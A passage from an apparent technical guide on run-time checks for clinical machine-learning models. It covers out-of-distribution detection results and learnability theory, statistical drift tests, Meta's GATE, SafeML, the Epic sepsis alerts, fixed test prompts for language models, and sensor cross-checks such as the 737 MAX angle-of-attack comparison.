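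| Textures (surface patterns) | far | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| SSB-hard (closely related classes) | near | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (mislabelled ImageNet images) | none | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures are best cases because each comes from the detector that did best on that set. A hospital would have to choose a detector before it knew which unusual inputs it would receive. However, some of the older sets contain objects that belong to ImageNet classes, so some of the decisions counted as misses were correct.

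The near and far labels predict difficulty only roughly. Textures counts as far but was harder than NINCO, and *MM++* (2026) puts NINCO among the far sets. *AOE* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.803 on near images but only 0.778 on far ones. The labels reflect how similar the images look to people, which may not match how well a network can tell them apart.

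No score is best in every setting. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that, for an older network, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.898 on Textures but 0.637 on iNaturalist. Its average on the far out-of-distribution datasets was 0.743, compared with 0.852 for the highest class probability. But newer versions of the distance, which first scale the features to a common length, had the lowest miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k for six of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested.

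Recent methods often do better on far sets than on near ones. The method in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) greatly improved results on the far sets, most of all on Textures, but consistently worsened them on SSB-hard. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) used a model that links images with text and reached 0.967 on Textures but 0.842 on NINCO.

The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k look enough like ImageNet classes that people had already mislabelled them. Earlier annotators could not confidently assign 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to any class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had these reviewed again and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the thousand classes, such as a small freshwater fish labelled as an electric ray. With 655 images, chance could change a miss rate by up to about four percentage points, far too little to explain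 the gap between this set and the others.

The researchers also tested models that compare an image with written class names. The best of these missed 71.8% of the odd images. A language model then listed close relatives of each class, and the detector raised an alarm when those names accounted for too much of an image's total similarity. This reduced the miss rate to 51.3%. When the researchers supplied the true names of the odd objects, it fell to 6.0%. A hospital may likewise gain more from listing the kinds of patients its model should not score than from buying a better general detector.

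Some published gains come from a detector learning to recognise its test set. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, examined detectors fitted on images unlike the training data ("odd" images) as well as normal ones. Such detectors are usually fitted on one half of an odd set and tested on the other. Under this test, a simple detector fitted on all the features reached an AUROC of 0.989 on ImageNet and 0.945 on CIFAR-100. When Lee and Kang fitted it on other odd sets and tested it on one it had never seen, the figures fell to 0.917 and 0.747. A score that used no odd images reached 0.891 and 0.808, so on CIFAR-100 fitting on other odd sets gave a worse result than using none. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation set, which is common practice, did not inflate the results. A buyer should therefore ask whether the odd data in a vendor's test came from a source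 not used for fitting.

### Whether one detector can cover every unknown

Better engineering cannot remove all of these failures. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of input that is unlike the training data.

They consider an algorithm A that receives a sample S of n normal examples and returns a detector. Let R(h) be the error of a detector h on a mixture of normal and odd inputs. Detection is learnable over a collection of situations if, in every one of them,

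E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows.

Here inf R(h) is the lowest error that the permitted detectors can approach. With enough normal data, the algorithm's error must come arbitrarily close to this value, whatever the odd inputs are.

A simplified example shows why this can fail. Suppose normal heart rates are spread evenly from 60 to 100 and odd ones from 90 to 130, so that a quarter of each group lies in the overlap. An alarm above 100 misses a quarter of the odd inputs, while an alarm above 90 wrongly flags a quarter of the normal ones. If a share α of all inputs is odd, the error rate is 0.25α for the higher threshold and 0.25(1 − α) for the lower one. The higher threshold is better when α is below one half and the lower one is better when α is above it, but we cannot determine α from any amount of normal data alone.

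Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result even when the normal and odd inputs do not overlap, provided the permitted detectors have limited flexibility. The result holds because the odd inputs could lie anywhere that the normal ones do not. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of the paper, extends the impossibility results to AUROC.

These theorems rule out a universal detector, but not useful ones. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable when odd images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style, and they recommend different algorithms for different situations. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection is learnable whenever a known minimum distance τ separates the normal inputs from the odd ones. The detector can accept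 every input within τ of a training example. As the sample grows, it accepts nearly all normal inputs, and it never accepts an odd one. If the normal inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the number of examples needed has a fixed upper bound. Detection is not guaranteed to be learnable if normal and odd inputs are separate but can be arbitrarily close together.

In practice, there has to be a gap τ between valid and invalid inputs, and someone has to know how large it is. A temperature recorded in Fahrenheit lies far from every valid Celsius reading. But no gap in vital signs separates 17-year-old patients from 18-year-olds, so more adult records would not help a detector tell them apart, although a recorded date of birth would.

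### Whether unusual inputs are the ones that matter

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on an ordinary classifier measure the wrong thing. The highest class probability and the energy indicate how uncertain the classification is, and feature distances indicate whether the input's features are atypical. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different source than the training data, and the paper argues that no adjustment of the formulas can make them measure that probability.

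Their evidence shows that scores based on a model's uncertainty can mistake normal images for odd ones and odd images for normal ones. Many ImageNet photographs are normal but show several objects, so the model is unsure of the label. The scores separated these from odd images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The model confidently labeled pictures of striped surfaces, which belong to no ImageNet class, and the scores did about as well as chance on them. Across 14 networks and three sets of odd images, a check based on the highest class probability missed an average of 66.5% of the odd images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

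Modeling how probable each input is doesn't solve the problem of detecting odd inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which normal values follow a bell curve around 0 and odd values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data treats values further from 0 in either direction as odder, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating higher values as odder gives 0.92, but this relies on knowing that odd values tend to be higher, which can't be learned from the normal data.

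Li and colleagues also tested common remedies. Detection improved slowly as models got larger. Training with odd examples improved the detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images that the model should have handled, such as blurred ones. Adding an "other" class worked only when the odd inputs the model met in use resembled those in training.

They recommend that developers first decide whether a model should cope with a change or flag it. For example, if a hospital's new thermometers report an extra decimal place, the model should score the patients as before, and an alarm would only waste the staff's time.

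Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would accept the patient on beta blockers, because the patient's record resembles the training data, yet the model may underestimate that patient's risk. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes another cause of such errors. The way developers tune the training may cause a traffic-sign detector to fail to learn a sign that appears in its training images.

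There are two good replies to the critique. First, an unusual input matters even if the model handles it correctly, because nobody has measured the model's accuracy on such inputs. The hospital may know how often its scores are right for typical adults, but that rate is a poor guide to their accuracy for a patient with a blood pressure of 170 over 51. Second, flagging the ambiguous photographs is a mistake if the aim is to find images from a different source, but sensible if the aim is to withhold doubtful answers. Dario and colleagues note that many detectors designed to find out-of-distribution inputs can also be used to withhold such answers.

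The critique therefore applies most strongly to broad claims, such as a vendor's promise that a confidence score will identify unfamiliar patients. A hospital that wants to catch errors should test how well the score detects them. If it wants to exclude children, it should check each patient's age.

### Language models

A large language model may be trained on much of the public internet, and its developer often does not disclose the training text. A hospital that buys such a model without access to that text cannot compute how far an input is from it. Even if the hospital had the data, the comparison might reveal little, since almost any request resembles something in a collection that large.

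One score remains available if the provider reveals the model's word probabilities. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, token by token, where a token is a word or part of one:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A correct note full of rare drug names may have high perplexity, while a standard discharge letter with the wrong dose may have low perplexity. Li and colleagues describe a related problem with any score based on probability. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with equal numbers of dogs and cats. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds gives every dog a lower probability than every cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals.

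There is less published evidence on language than on images. Li and colleagues tested BART, a small language model by current standards, after training it to decide whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. At a 5% false-alarm rate, four scores based on the model's outputs missed at least 95% of sentence pairs from a set built on image captions. For pairs built from Wikipedia questions, the paper's table gives miss rates of 83% to 88%, although its text gives rates above 92%. The scores did not reliably separate the sources, but this does not show that accepting the pairs was dangerous. The caption set uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many of those pairs correctly.

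Such tests are also hard to interpret when the training data are undisclosed. In Li and colleagues' image experiments, models detected odd images much better if their earlier training had included a larger collection that those images came from. With a commercial language model, outsiders usually cannot check whether a supposedly unfamiliar text was in the training data.

A hospital can instead use its own tests as the reference data. Suppose it has tested its model for drafting handover notes on, say, 5,000 patient files from adult wards. A separate model can turn each file into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and a nearest-neighbour check can compare new files with those 5,000. A maternity file would probably be far from all of them and trigger an alarm, even if the drafting model's training data included a lot about childbirth. The alarm would mean that the hospital has no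 evidence of how well the drafting model handles such files.

This check depends on the general subject of a text, so it can miss a small change that matters. "Give potassium" and "do not give potassium" may produce nearly the same numbers. Someone trying to deceive the model can also write text that resembles ordinary notes, so the hospital would have to test for deceptive text separately.

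## Detecting change across many inputs

The new blood analyser's shift of 0.3 mmol/L can be detected only across many records. A drift test compares a set of recent records with the reference data and estimates how likely a difference that large would be by chance alone. The hospital first has to choose which records and fields to compare.

### Choosing the reference period, window and fields

With fixed reference data, such as the last year before the model went live, slow changes add up until the test detects them, but seasonal illness sets off alarms every winter. A moving reference, such as the previous week, adapts to the seasons but misses slow change. If an ageing analyser drifts by 0.01 mmol/L a week, the change from one week to the next is too small to notice, but after 30 weeks the error has reached 0.3 mmol/L. The hospital can run both comparisons, or compare each January with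 earlier Januaries.

The window is the period that the recent records cover. The day after the analyser change, a 14-day window contains only one day of shifted results, so its average has risen by 0.02 mmol/L. A one-day window shows the full shift but contains fewer records. Subasri and colleagues chose 14 days for their Toronto hospitals because the average stay was just under two weeks and the window still held enough cases.

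Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, measured how much the number of records affects the detection of change. They raised the share of men in sets of chest X-rays and computed a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if nothing had changed. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, but with 4,000 it fell below the usual limit of 0.05 once the share of men had risen by 40%. A large provider takes 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

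The hospital should test for changes in the fields the model uses, how often each is missing, and the model's scores. It can also split the data by ward or device, since a fault in one of 14 wards hardly changes the hospital's average. But every extra field or ward adds a test that can raise a false alarm.

### Comparing two sets of values

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares cumulative shares. Write F(z) for the share of records with a value of z or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two sets:

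Z = max_z |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|.

If potassium follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L, the analyser's shift of 0.3 mmol/L produces a gap of 0.24. With 100 records in each set, chance produces a gap above roughly 0.19 only 5% of the time, so the test will usually find the shift. With 20,000 records in each set, that 5% threshold falls to 0.014. The test will then usually raise an alarm even for a shift of only 0.02 mmol/L, which produces a gap of 0.016 but would not affect any treatment.

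The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares of records in a few bands. Suppose 20% of the reference records have a low heart rate, 60% a normal one and 20% a high one, and the shares become 10%, 50% and 40%. If eᵢ is the old share in band i and aᵢ the new one, then

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)
= (−0.10) ln(0.10/0.20) + (−0.10) ln(0.50/0.60) + 0.20 ln(0.40/0.20)
= 0.069 + 0.018 + 0.139 ≈ 0.23.

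By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change. Here the index stays just below 0.25 although the share of patients with a high heart rate has doubled. The rule also uses the same thresholds regardless of the number of records. With ten bands and 100 records in each set, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, while with 20,000 records in each it produces less than 0.001. An empty band makes the index infinite, so software usually adds a small constant to every share.

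The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative curves. For the analyser it is 0.3 mmol/L, which a clinician can judge directly.

All three measures examine one field at a time. Suppose a software fault attaches each patient's diastolic pressure to another patient's systolic pressure. Neither field's distribution changes, so no test on a single field can detect the fault. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 for distant ones:

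κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ)

MMD² = (average κ within the reference data) + (average κ within the new data) − 2 × (average κ between them).

In a simplified case, half the reference patients have both pressures one standard deviation above the mean, and the other half have both one standard deviation below it. After the fault, every patient has one pressure high and the other low. With σ set to 2, the median distance between records, the average similarity is 0.51 within each set and 0.14 between them. MMD² is then about 0.75, compared with 0 for identical distributions. To get a p-value, software repeatedly shuffles the records into two random sets and counts how often their MMD is at least as large. This is slow for large sets because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records.

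### Testing the model's predictions

A test can also compare the model's predictions before and after a date. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton argued for this in *Failing Loudly* (2018), an early systematic comparison of drift tests. They altered two standard small-image datasets, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing some or all examples of one class, and measured how often each method detected the change. The table gives the share of shifts that four of the methods detected.

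| What the test compared | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The model's class probabilities, one at a time | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Compressed images, with MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained to tell old images from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The model's own probabilities worked best overall, and a live system already computes them. The hospital's model produces a single score, so one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would be enough. Detection was much harder when only some images had changed. With 100 new images, the test on predictions found 64% of the shifts that affected every image but 25% of those that affected one in ten. A test on predictions also misses any change that doesn't affect them, and the troponin upgrade in Toronto may have been such a change.

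Rabanser and colleagues also ran their tests on the original split of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images supposedly come from the same distribution. The tests detected a shift because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. The difference was far too large to be due to chance, but it did not harm the classifier.

### Many fields and many looks

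Suppose the hospital tests 40 independent fields, each at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 40 fields, a field raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the fields are related. But real changes now have to be larger to be detected. For an average, the required difference rises from about 2.0 to 3.2 standard errors.

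The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/40, and flags the fields with the k smallest p-values. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 and the others exceed 0.1, Bonferroni flags one field and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three. For independent fields, the procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged fields to 5%. It is therefore better suited to listing fields for an engineer to inspect than to triggering an alarm that stops the model.

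Testing every day causes the same problem. A single test run daily at the 5% level produces about 18 false alarms a year. Subasri and colleagues simulated daily checks over 550 days. If nothing changed in that time, a fixed 5% limit would produce about 27 false alarms on average. These would come in clusters, since neighbouring 14-day windows share 13 days. The researchers tuned the limit along with the window length.

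Sequential methods allow for repeated looks from the start. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that point in the same direction. If zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which day t's value exceeds its normal level, then

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5),

and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. If the daily values are independent and follow a bell curve, false alarms come about once in 930 days on average. After a lasting rise of one standard deviation, S grows by about 0.5 a day and the alarm comes after about ten days. A rule that looked at each day separately and had the same false-alarm rate would take about 52 days. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on monitoring clinical AI, lists work that applied CUSUM both to unusual inputs and to model performance.

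Another approach turns the test into a series of bets, so staff can check the result at any time. Software repeatedly draws one recent record and one reference record, and a classifier trained on earlier pairs guesses which is recent. The software starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fifth of its money on each guess. A right guess multiplies the money by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8. If nothing has changed, the classifier is right half the time and the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20.

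If a shift lets the classifier guess right 60% of the time, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 150 pairs. While nothing changes, though, the money shrinks at about the same rate. If the shift comes after 1,000 uneventful pairs, the test needs roughly 1,000 more to recover its losses before it can raise an alarm. Restarting the bet regularly avoids this delay, but each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

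Records that depend on each other can undermine both methods. A patient who stays for two weeks contributes many similar records, so the hospital might use only one record per patient. Rabanser and colleagues left drift detection on continuous streams as an open problem, partly because neighbouring observations are strongly correlated.

### Daily summaries at Meta

When data has tens of thousands of fields, some are almost always broken, but most of the faults do not matter. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Meta, where models retrain automatically on each new day's data. Meta checked the data against schemas, but faulty data still reached the models. Engineers also received an alert whenever a field's share of filled-in values dropped by more than 30%, but so many of these alerts were false that the engineers silenced them.

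The researchers built a system called GATE, which judges a whole day's data at once:

1. Software reduces each field to six numbers for the day: the share of values present, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of different values, the share of the most common value, and the Wasserstein distance from the previous day.
2. It converts each number into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from its average over the previous seven days. If a field is normally 90% complete with a standard deviation of one point, a day at 85% scores −5.
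3. It groups fields whose summaries tend to move together and averages the sizes of their z-scores. Ten fields that all record how long someone watched a video then count as one piece of evidence.
4. It compares the day's list of averages with those of earlier days without failures and measures the distance to the closest ones. A large distance raises an alarm.

Comparing a day with individual earlier days, rather than with one long-term average, allows a Sunday to match other Sundays. After an alarm, engineers can look up the groups and fields with the largest z-scores. In one case, a model's performance had dropped and the cause was still unknown after several days of searching. The most unusual group consisted mostly of audio fields, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

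Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month in the summer of 2022 and more than 20,000 fields. The models predicted whether a user would click on a recommendation. A day counted as a failure if the rise in prediction error, the gap between the predicted probabilities and the share of clicks, or the drop in clicks exceeded its set limit. Three sets of limits defined three levels of severity. Failures made up 17% to 33% of days in one dataset and 44% to 59% in the other.

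The main measure was precision, the share of alarms that were correct, at the threshold that caught 90% of failures. On the dataset with fewer failures, GATE's precision averaged 2.9 times that of the baseline, an earlier nearest-neighbour method. The baseline also compared daily summaries but did not scale them against recent days or group related fields. On the other dataset, GATE's precision was 1.3 times the baseline's. GATE had about twice the precision of the other methods at the two milder severity levels of the first dataset, but a test based on the Wasserstein distance alone matched it at the most severe level and at one level of the second dataset. On average precision, which covers all thresholds, GATE scored 2.3 times the baseline on the first dataset but 0.9 times on the second.

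These gains are based on few events. At the most severe level, 17% of a month is about five days, so one extra false alarm would change the precision considerably. The researchers also found the 90% threshold in hindsight, but a team using GATE would have to set one in advance. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so a 2.9-fold gain means the baseline's precision was about a third or less for at least one severity level. Raising an alarm every day would have achieved a precision of 17% to 33%.

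The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised many false alarms at Meta. Shankar and colleagues blame its use of the single largest gap between the two distributions, which they say can be large when only 1% of records are outliers. But in the standard test, changing 1% of the records moves the statistic by at most 0.01. With enough records, even a change that small is statistically significant, which may explain the alarms better. Meta's version also used 99 percentiles of each field. If it compared the values at those percentiles, one extreme value at the highest percentile could have produced a large gap.

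### SafeML

GATE looks for days of data that will damage a model. SafeML, a method introduced in 2020, uses distances between distributions to judge whether a classifier's current answers can be trusted. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works. During training, software stores the cumulative distribution of each field for each class. In use, it collects a batch of inputs, sorts them by the class the model assigned, and measures how far each group's fields lie from the stored distributions. If the distance is small, the system uses the model's answers. If it is slightly too large, the system collects more data, and if it is much too large, the system can call an operator.

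SafeML can use several distances, including Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein. The Cramér–von Mises distance adds up the squared gaps between the curves, and the Anderson–Darling distance does the same but gives more weight to the extremes, where a few very sick patients would appear.

The original method did not specify a batch size or a threshold. Farhad and colleagues measured the difference between their training and test data and calculated how many samples a statistical test needs to detect a difference of that size reliably. For a model that classified driving styles in a simulator, the test needed 91 frames, which they increased to 120, or four seconds of driving. They based the threshold on the distance between the training data and the test cases that the model got wrong. For one model, the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.083 for wrong answers and 0.019 for correct ones.

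When a system is in use, nobody can sort its answers into right and wrong beforehand. When the researchers tested whole batches, they compared batches with only wrong answers to batches with 80% right answers, leaving out the harder cases in between. Detection worked for moderate drivers but much less well for dangerous ones. On traffic signs, the distances completely separated right answers from wrong ones, but most of the wrong answers were for signs of a type that the researchers had deliberately left out of training.

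According to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), later work extended SafeML to time series and to models that predict a number, such as a hospital's risk score. *Q-SafeML* (Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos, 2025) still describes setting the threshold as a challenge.

### Separating harmful change from harmless change

In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis-warning model from the software company Epic. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call its alerts spurious. They write that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patient population and therefore the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. A co-author of the letter chaired the committee that made the decision.

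Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after, daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the number of inpatients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Part of this rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have had an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would make only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from changes in those who stayed. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so their figures are not evidence that the model had become less accurate. But nurses did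 have more alerts to answer, and the hospital had paused the model after nurses complained. A drift test on the model's outputs could have found the change early, since the share of patients with alerts had already reached 15% in the third week.

A change can also be obvious in the data but hardly affect the usual measure of performance. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 arrived in Mississauga, Canada. A test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the first wave after a delay, but the model's AUROC, averaged over 14 conditions, barely changed. The change may still have been harmful, because an average can hide a decline for one condition, and they found that scores for individual conditions changed more. In Toronto, changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests reduced the AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory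 disease.

To find out whether a change does harm, the hospital needs correct answers, or labels. These arrive late, after 24 hours for the hospital's risk score and two weeks for the Toronto model that predicts death. Kore and colleagues suggest using a drift alarm to decide when to pay for labels that would otherwise be too expensive. Staff should also check that the labelled sample still represents the patients. For example, if they review a fixed number of records from each old ward, they will learn nothing about patients in a new one.

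A small sample can give a warning of change, but a larger one gives much stronger evidence. Suppose the hospital reviews 50 patients to whom the model gave a 20% risk. If the model is still accurate, about ten should deteriorate, with a standard deviation of 2.8. If the new sepsis treatment has reduced the true risk to 8%, about four will, which is suggestive but not conclusive. With 500 patients, the hospital would expect 100 deteriorations and see about 40, a difference of nearly seven standard deviations.

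Rabanser and colleagues reduced the labelling further by choosing which examples to label. They trained a classifier to tell old data from new, then checked the model's accuracy on the examples the classifier most confidently identified as new. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the examples. The method would not help with the sepsis treatment, which leaves the patients' records unchanged, so the hospital has to label a random sample in that case.

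### Fixed test prompts for language models

When a hospital uses a language model through a provider, the provider may update the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without notice. Handover notes can then get worse even though the patient files have not changed. The hospital can detect this by sending the same test prompts every day and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Because the prompts are fixed, a lasting change in the answers must come from the provider's system or from the hospital's own software around it.

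The wording of the answers will vary, since language models often choose among likely words at random. The hospital should therefore score what matters, such as whether a note gives the right potassium result. It should first run the prompts several times to learn how much the scores normally vary.

Suppose a model is tested on 200 invented patient files with known answers. It handled 190 correctly last month and handles 176 correctly today. Comparing the two totals gives a p-value of about 0.01. Comparing the results file by file is more sensitive. If 18 files went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, the p-value is about 0.004, which is the chance that 22 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly. A daily comparison also needs a sequential method, or false alarms will accumulate.

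Fixed prompts detect only changes that affect the tested cases. If all 200 files describe adults on general wards, the prompts will miss an update that spoils notes about newborns. They also can't detect new kinds of patients, so the hospital still needs drift tests on its live data. Running both helps to locate a fault. If the live notes change while the test answers stay the same, the staff should look first at the patient files.

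## Checking inputs against one another

A drift test needs many records, but comparing two readings of the same quantity can reveal a fault in a single record, as it did with the two pulse readings when the oxygen sensor slipped on a patient's finger. To use this comparison as a run-time check, engineers have to work out how far apart two correct readings can be.

### How large a difference is suspicious

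Suppose two sensors measure a patient's heart rate h at the same moment. Each reading contains an error:

r₁ = h + e₁ and r₂ = h + e₂, so r₁ − r₂ = e₁ − e₂.

The true heart rate cancels out of the difference, so the check works equally well for calm and feverish patients. It requires only the usual size of the sensors' errors. If the errors are independent, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the standard deviation of the difference is √(σ₁² + σ₂²). For standard deviations of 2 and 3 beats per minute, that is √(4 + 9) = 3.6. If the sensors read 82 and 95, the difference is 13 beats, or 13/3.6 = 3.6 standard deviations. When errors follow a bell curve, two working sensors differ by at least that much about three times in 10,000, which would mean about six false alarms in the hospital's 20,000 records. Any error that both sensors share also cancels out, so the check cannot detect it.

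Two readings can reveal a fault but not which sensor has it. A model that receives only their average, 88.5, has no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose a nurse counts the pulse and gets 83, also with an error of 2. This count is 1 beat from the first sensor's reading and 12 beats, or 3.3 standard deviations, from the second's, so the second sensor is probably faulty. The median of the three readings is 83, and it would stay 83 if the faulty sensor read 180. But a count of 88 would be about two standard deviations from both sensors' readings and would not show which one is faulty.

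### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its flight control software included MCAS, a function that used no machine learning and pushed the nose down when this angle was high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, reported in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that wrong data from a single sensor activated MCAS before two crashes. The first, in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in March 2019, killed 157.

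In the first crash, a repair had left the sensor miscalibrated. The aircraft's electronics would have detected a broken circuit, but the circuit was intact, so they passed on the wrong angle labeled "valid". A warning that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard on every aircraft, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors' readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. Boeing based the limit on the sensors' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. When the difference is within the limit, the software takes the middle of three values: the two current readings and its previous result. This reduces the effect of a sensor that swings back and forth, but does not identify which sensor is faulty.

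If the electronics detect that one sensor has failed, MCAS continues with the other and no longer compares the two. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one did occur, the software would allow only one nose-down command, which could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees.

### Four kinds of cross-check

Comparing two identical sensors can reveal small faults because their readings should be close, but the sensors may share a design flaw. Two different kinds of sensor are less likely to share a flaw, but they may not measure quite the same thing. For example, a finger sensor detects pulses of blood, while a heart monitor detects the heart's electrical activity. In a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, some beats are too weak to produce a pulse at the finger. A difference of 15 beats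 per minute between the two readings may then be a sign of illness rather than a sensor fault.

Engineers can set the limit from data when they cannot derive it from the sensors' specifications. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) compares a car's GPS position with readings from its in-vehicle sensors and uses the largest difference in clean driving data as the limit. This avoids false alarms on that data, but one unusually poor reading can make the limit too high.

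A physical law or a bookkeeping identity can replace the second sensor. For example, a blood count lists five types of white cell, whose counts must add up to the total, apart from rounding. Similarly, haematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells, equals the number of red cells per litre times their average volume, so 5.0 × 10¹² cells per litre at 90 femtolitres each give 0.45. But many analysers calculate haematocrit from the other two values, in which case the equation holds even when the measurements are wrong. The hospital therefore needs to know which numbers the machine measured.

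Comparison with recent values, which laboratories call a delta check, is usually the weakest kind because the true value may have changed. It can still catch faults that pass every rule in the schema, such as swapped labels on two blood samples. If one patient's potassium goes from 3.6 to 5.4 overnight and another's goes from 5.3 to 3.5, a swap is a likely explanation. The check misses swaps between patients with similar results, and it also raises an alarm when a patient's potassium really has jumped. The hospital should repeat the test after an alarm, because a sudden change may be the deterioration that the model is meant to find.

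Physics can limit how much a value changes. *A Location Validation Technique to Mitigate GPS Spoofing Attacks* (2024) divides the distance a vehicle appears to have moved by the greatest distance it could have travelled in that time, and flags any result above 1. If a car can reach 40 metres per second, a jump of 60 metres in one second scores 1.5. The check can miss an error that grows gradually. If the car drives at 20 metres per second while its reported position moves ahead at 30, the score is only 0.75, but after a minute the position is 600 metres wrong.

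### Timing, missing readings and slow decay

Readings taken at different times can differ even when both are correct. If a patient's heart rate typically changes by 5 beats over ten minutes, two readings ten minutes apart should differ with a standard deviation of √(4 + 9 + 25) = 6.2. The difference of 13 beats is then only 2.1 standard deviations. The hospital can allow for the time between readings, as here, or compare only readings taken within a few seconds of each other. Both methods require the devices' clocks to agree.

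Two correct sensors can appear to disagree when the data from one are older than the data from the other. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that uses a camera to help decide where a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, should take its measurements. On a test drive, the camera data were 0.11 to 0.14 seconds old on average, but 5% were at least about 0.42 seconds old. An object approaching at 20 metres per second moves 8.4 metres in that time.

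During another session, the camera failed and delivered no images. The system continued with the lidar alone, but some newly appearing objects received as few as one to five measurement cells, compared with 117 to 123 in areas it already covered. A run-time check should report such cases separately as "could not compare", because if software treats a missing reading as agreement, a disconnected sensor will pass every test.

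Sensors can also degrade too slowly for a single comparison to detect. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists temperature changes that alter a sensor's calibration and vibrations that shift sensors relative to each other. If one of the hospital's heart-rate sensors starts reading 1 beat too high, each pair of readings still looks normal. But the average difference over 400 independent pairs has a standard deviation of 3.6/√400 = 0.18, so a shift of 1 beat is more than five standard deviations. A cumulative sum chart can track this difference from day to day. Unlike a drift test on heart rate, the chart does not react when sicker patients arrive, because their condition affects both readings. Staff still have to test both sensors against a trusted instrument to learn which one has drifted.

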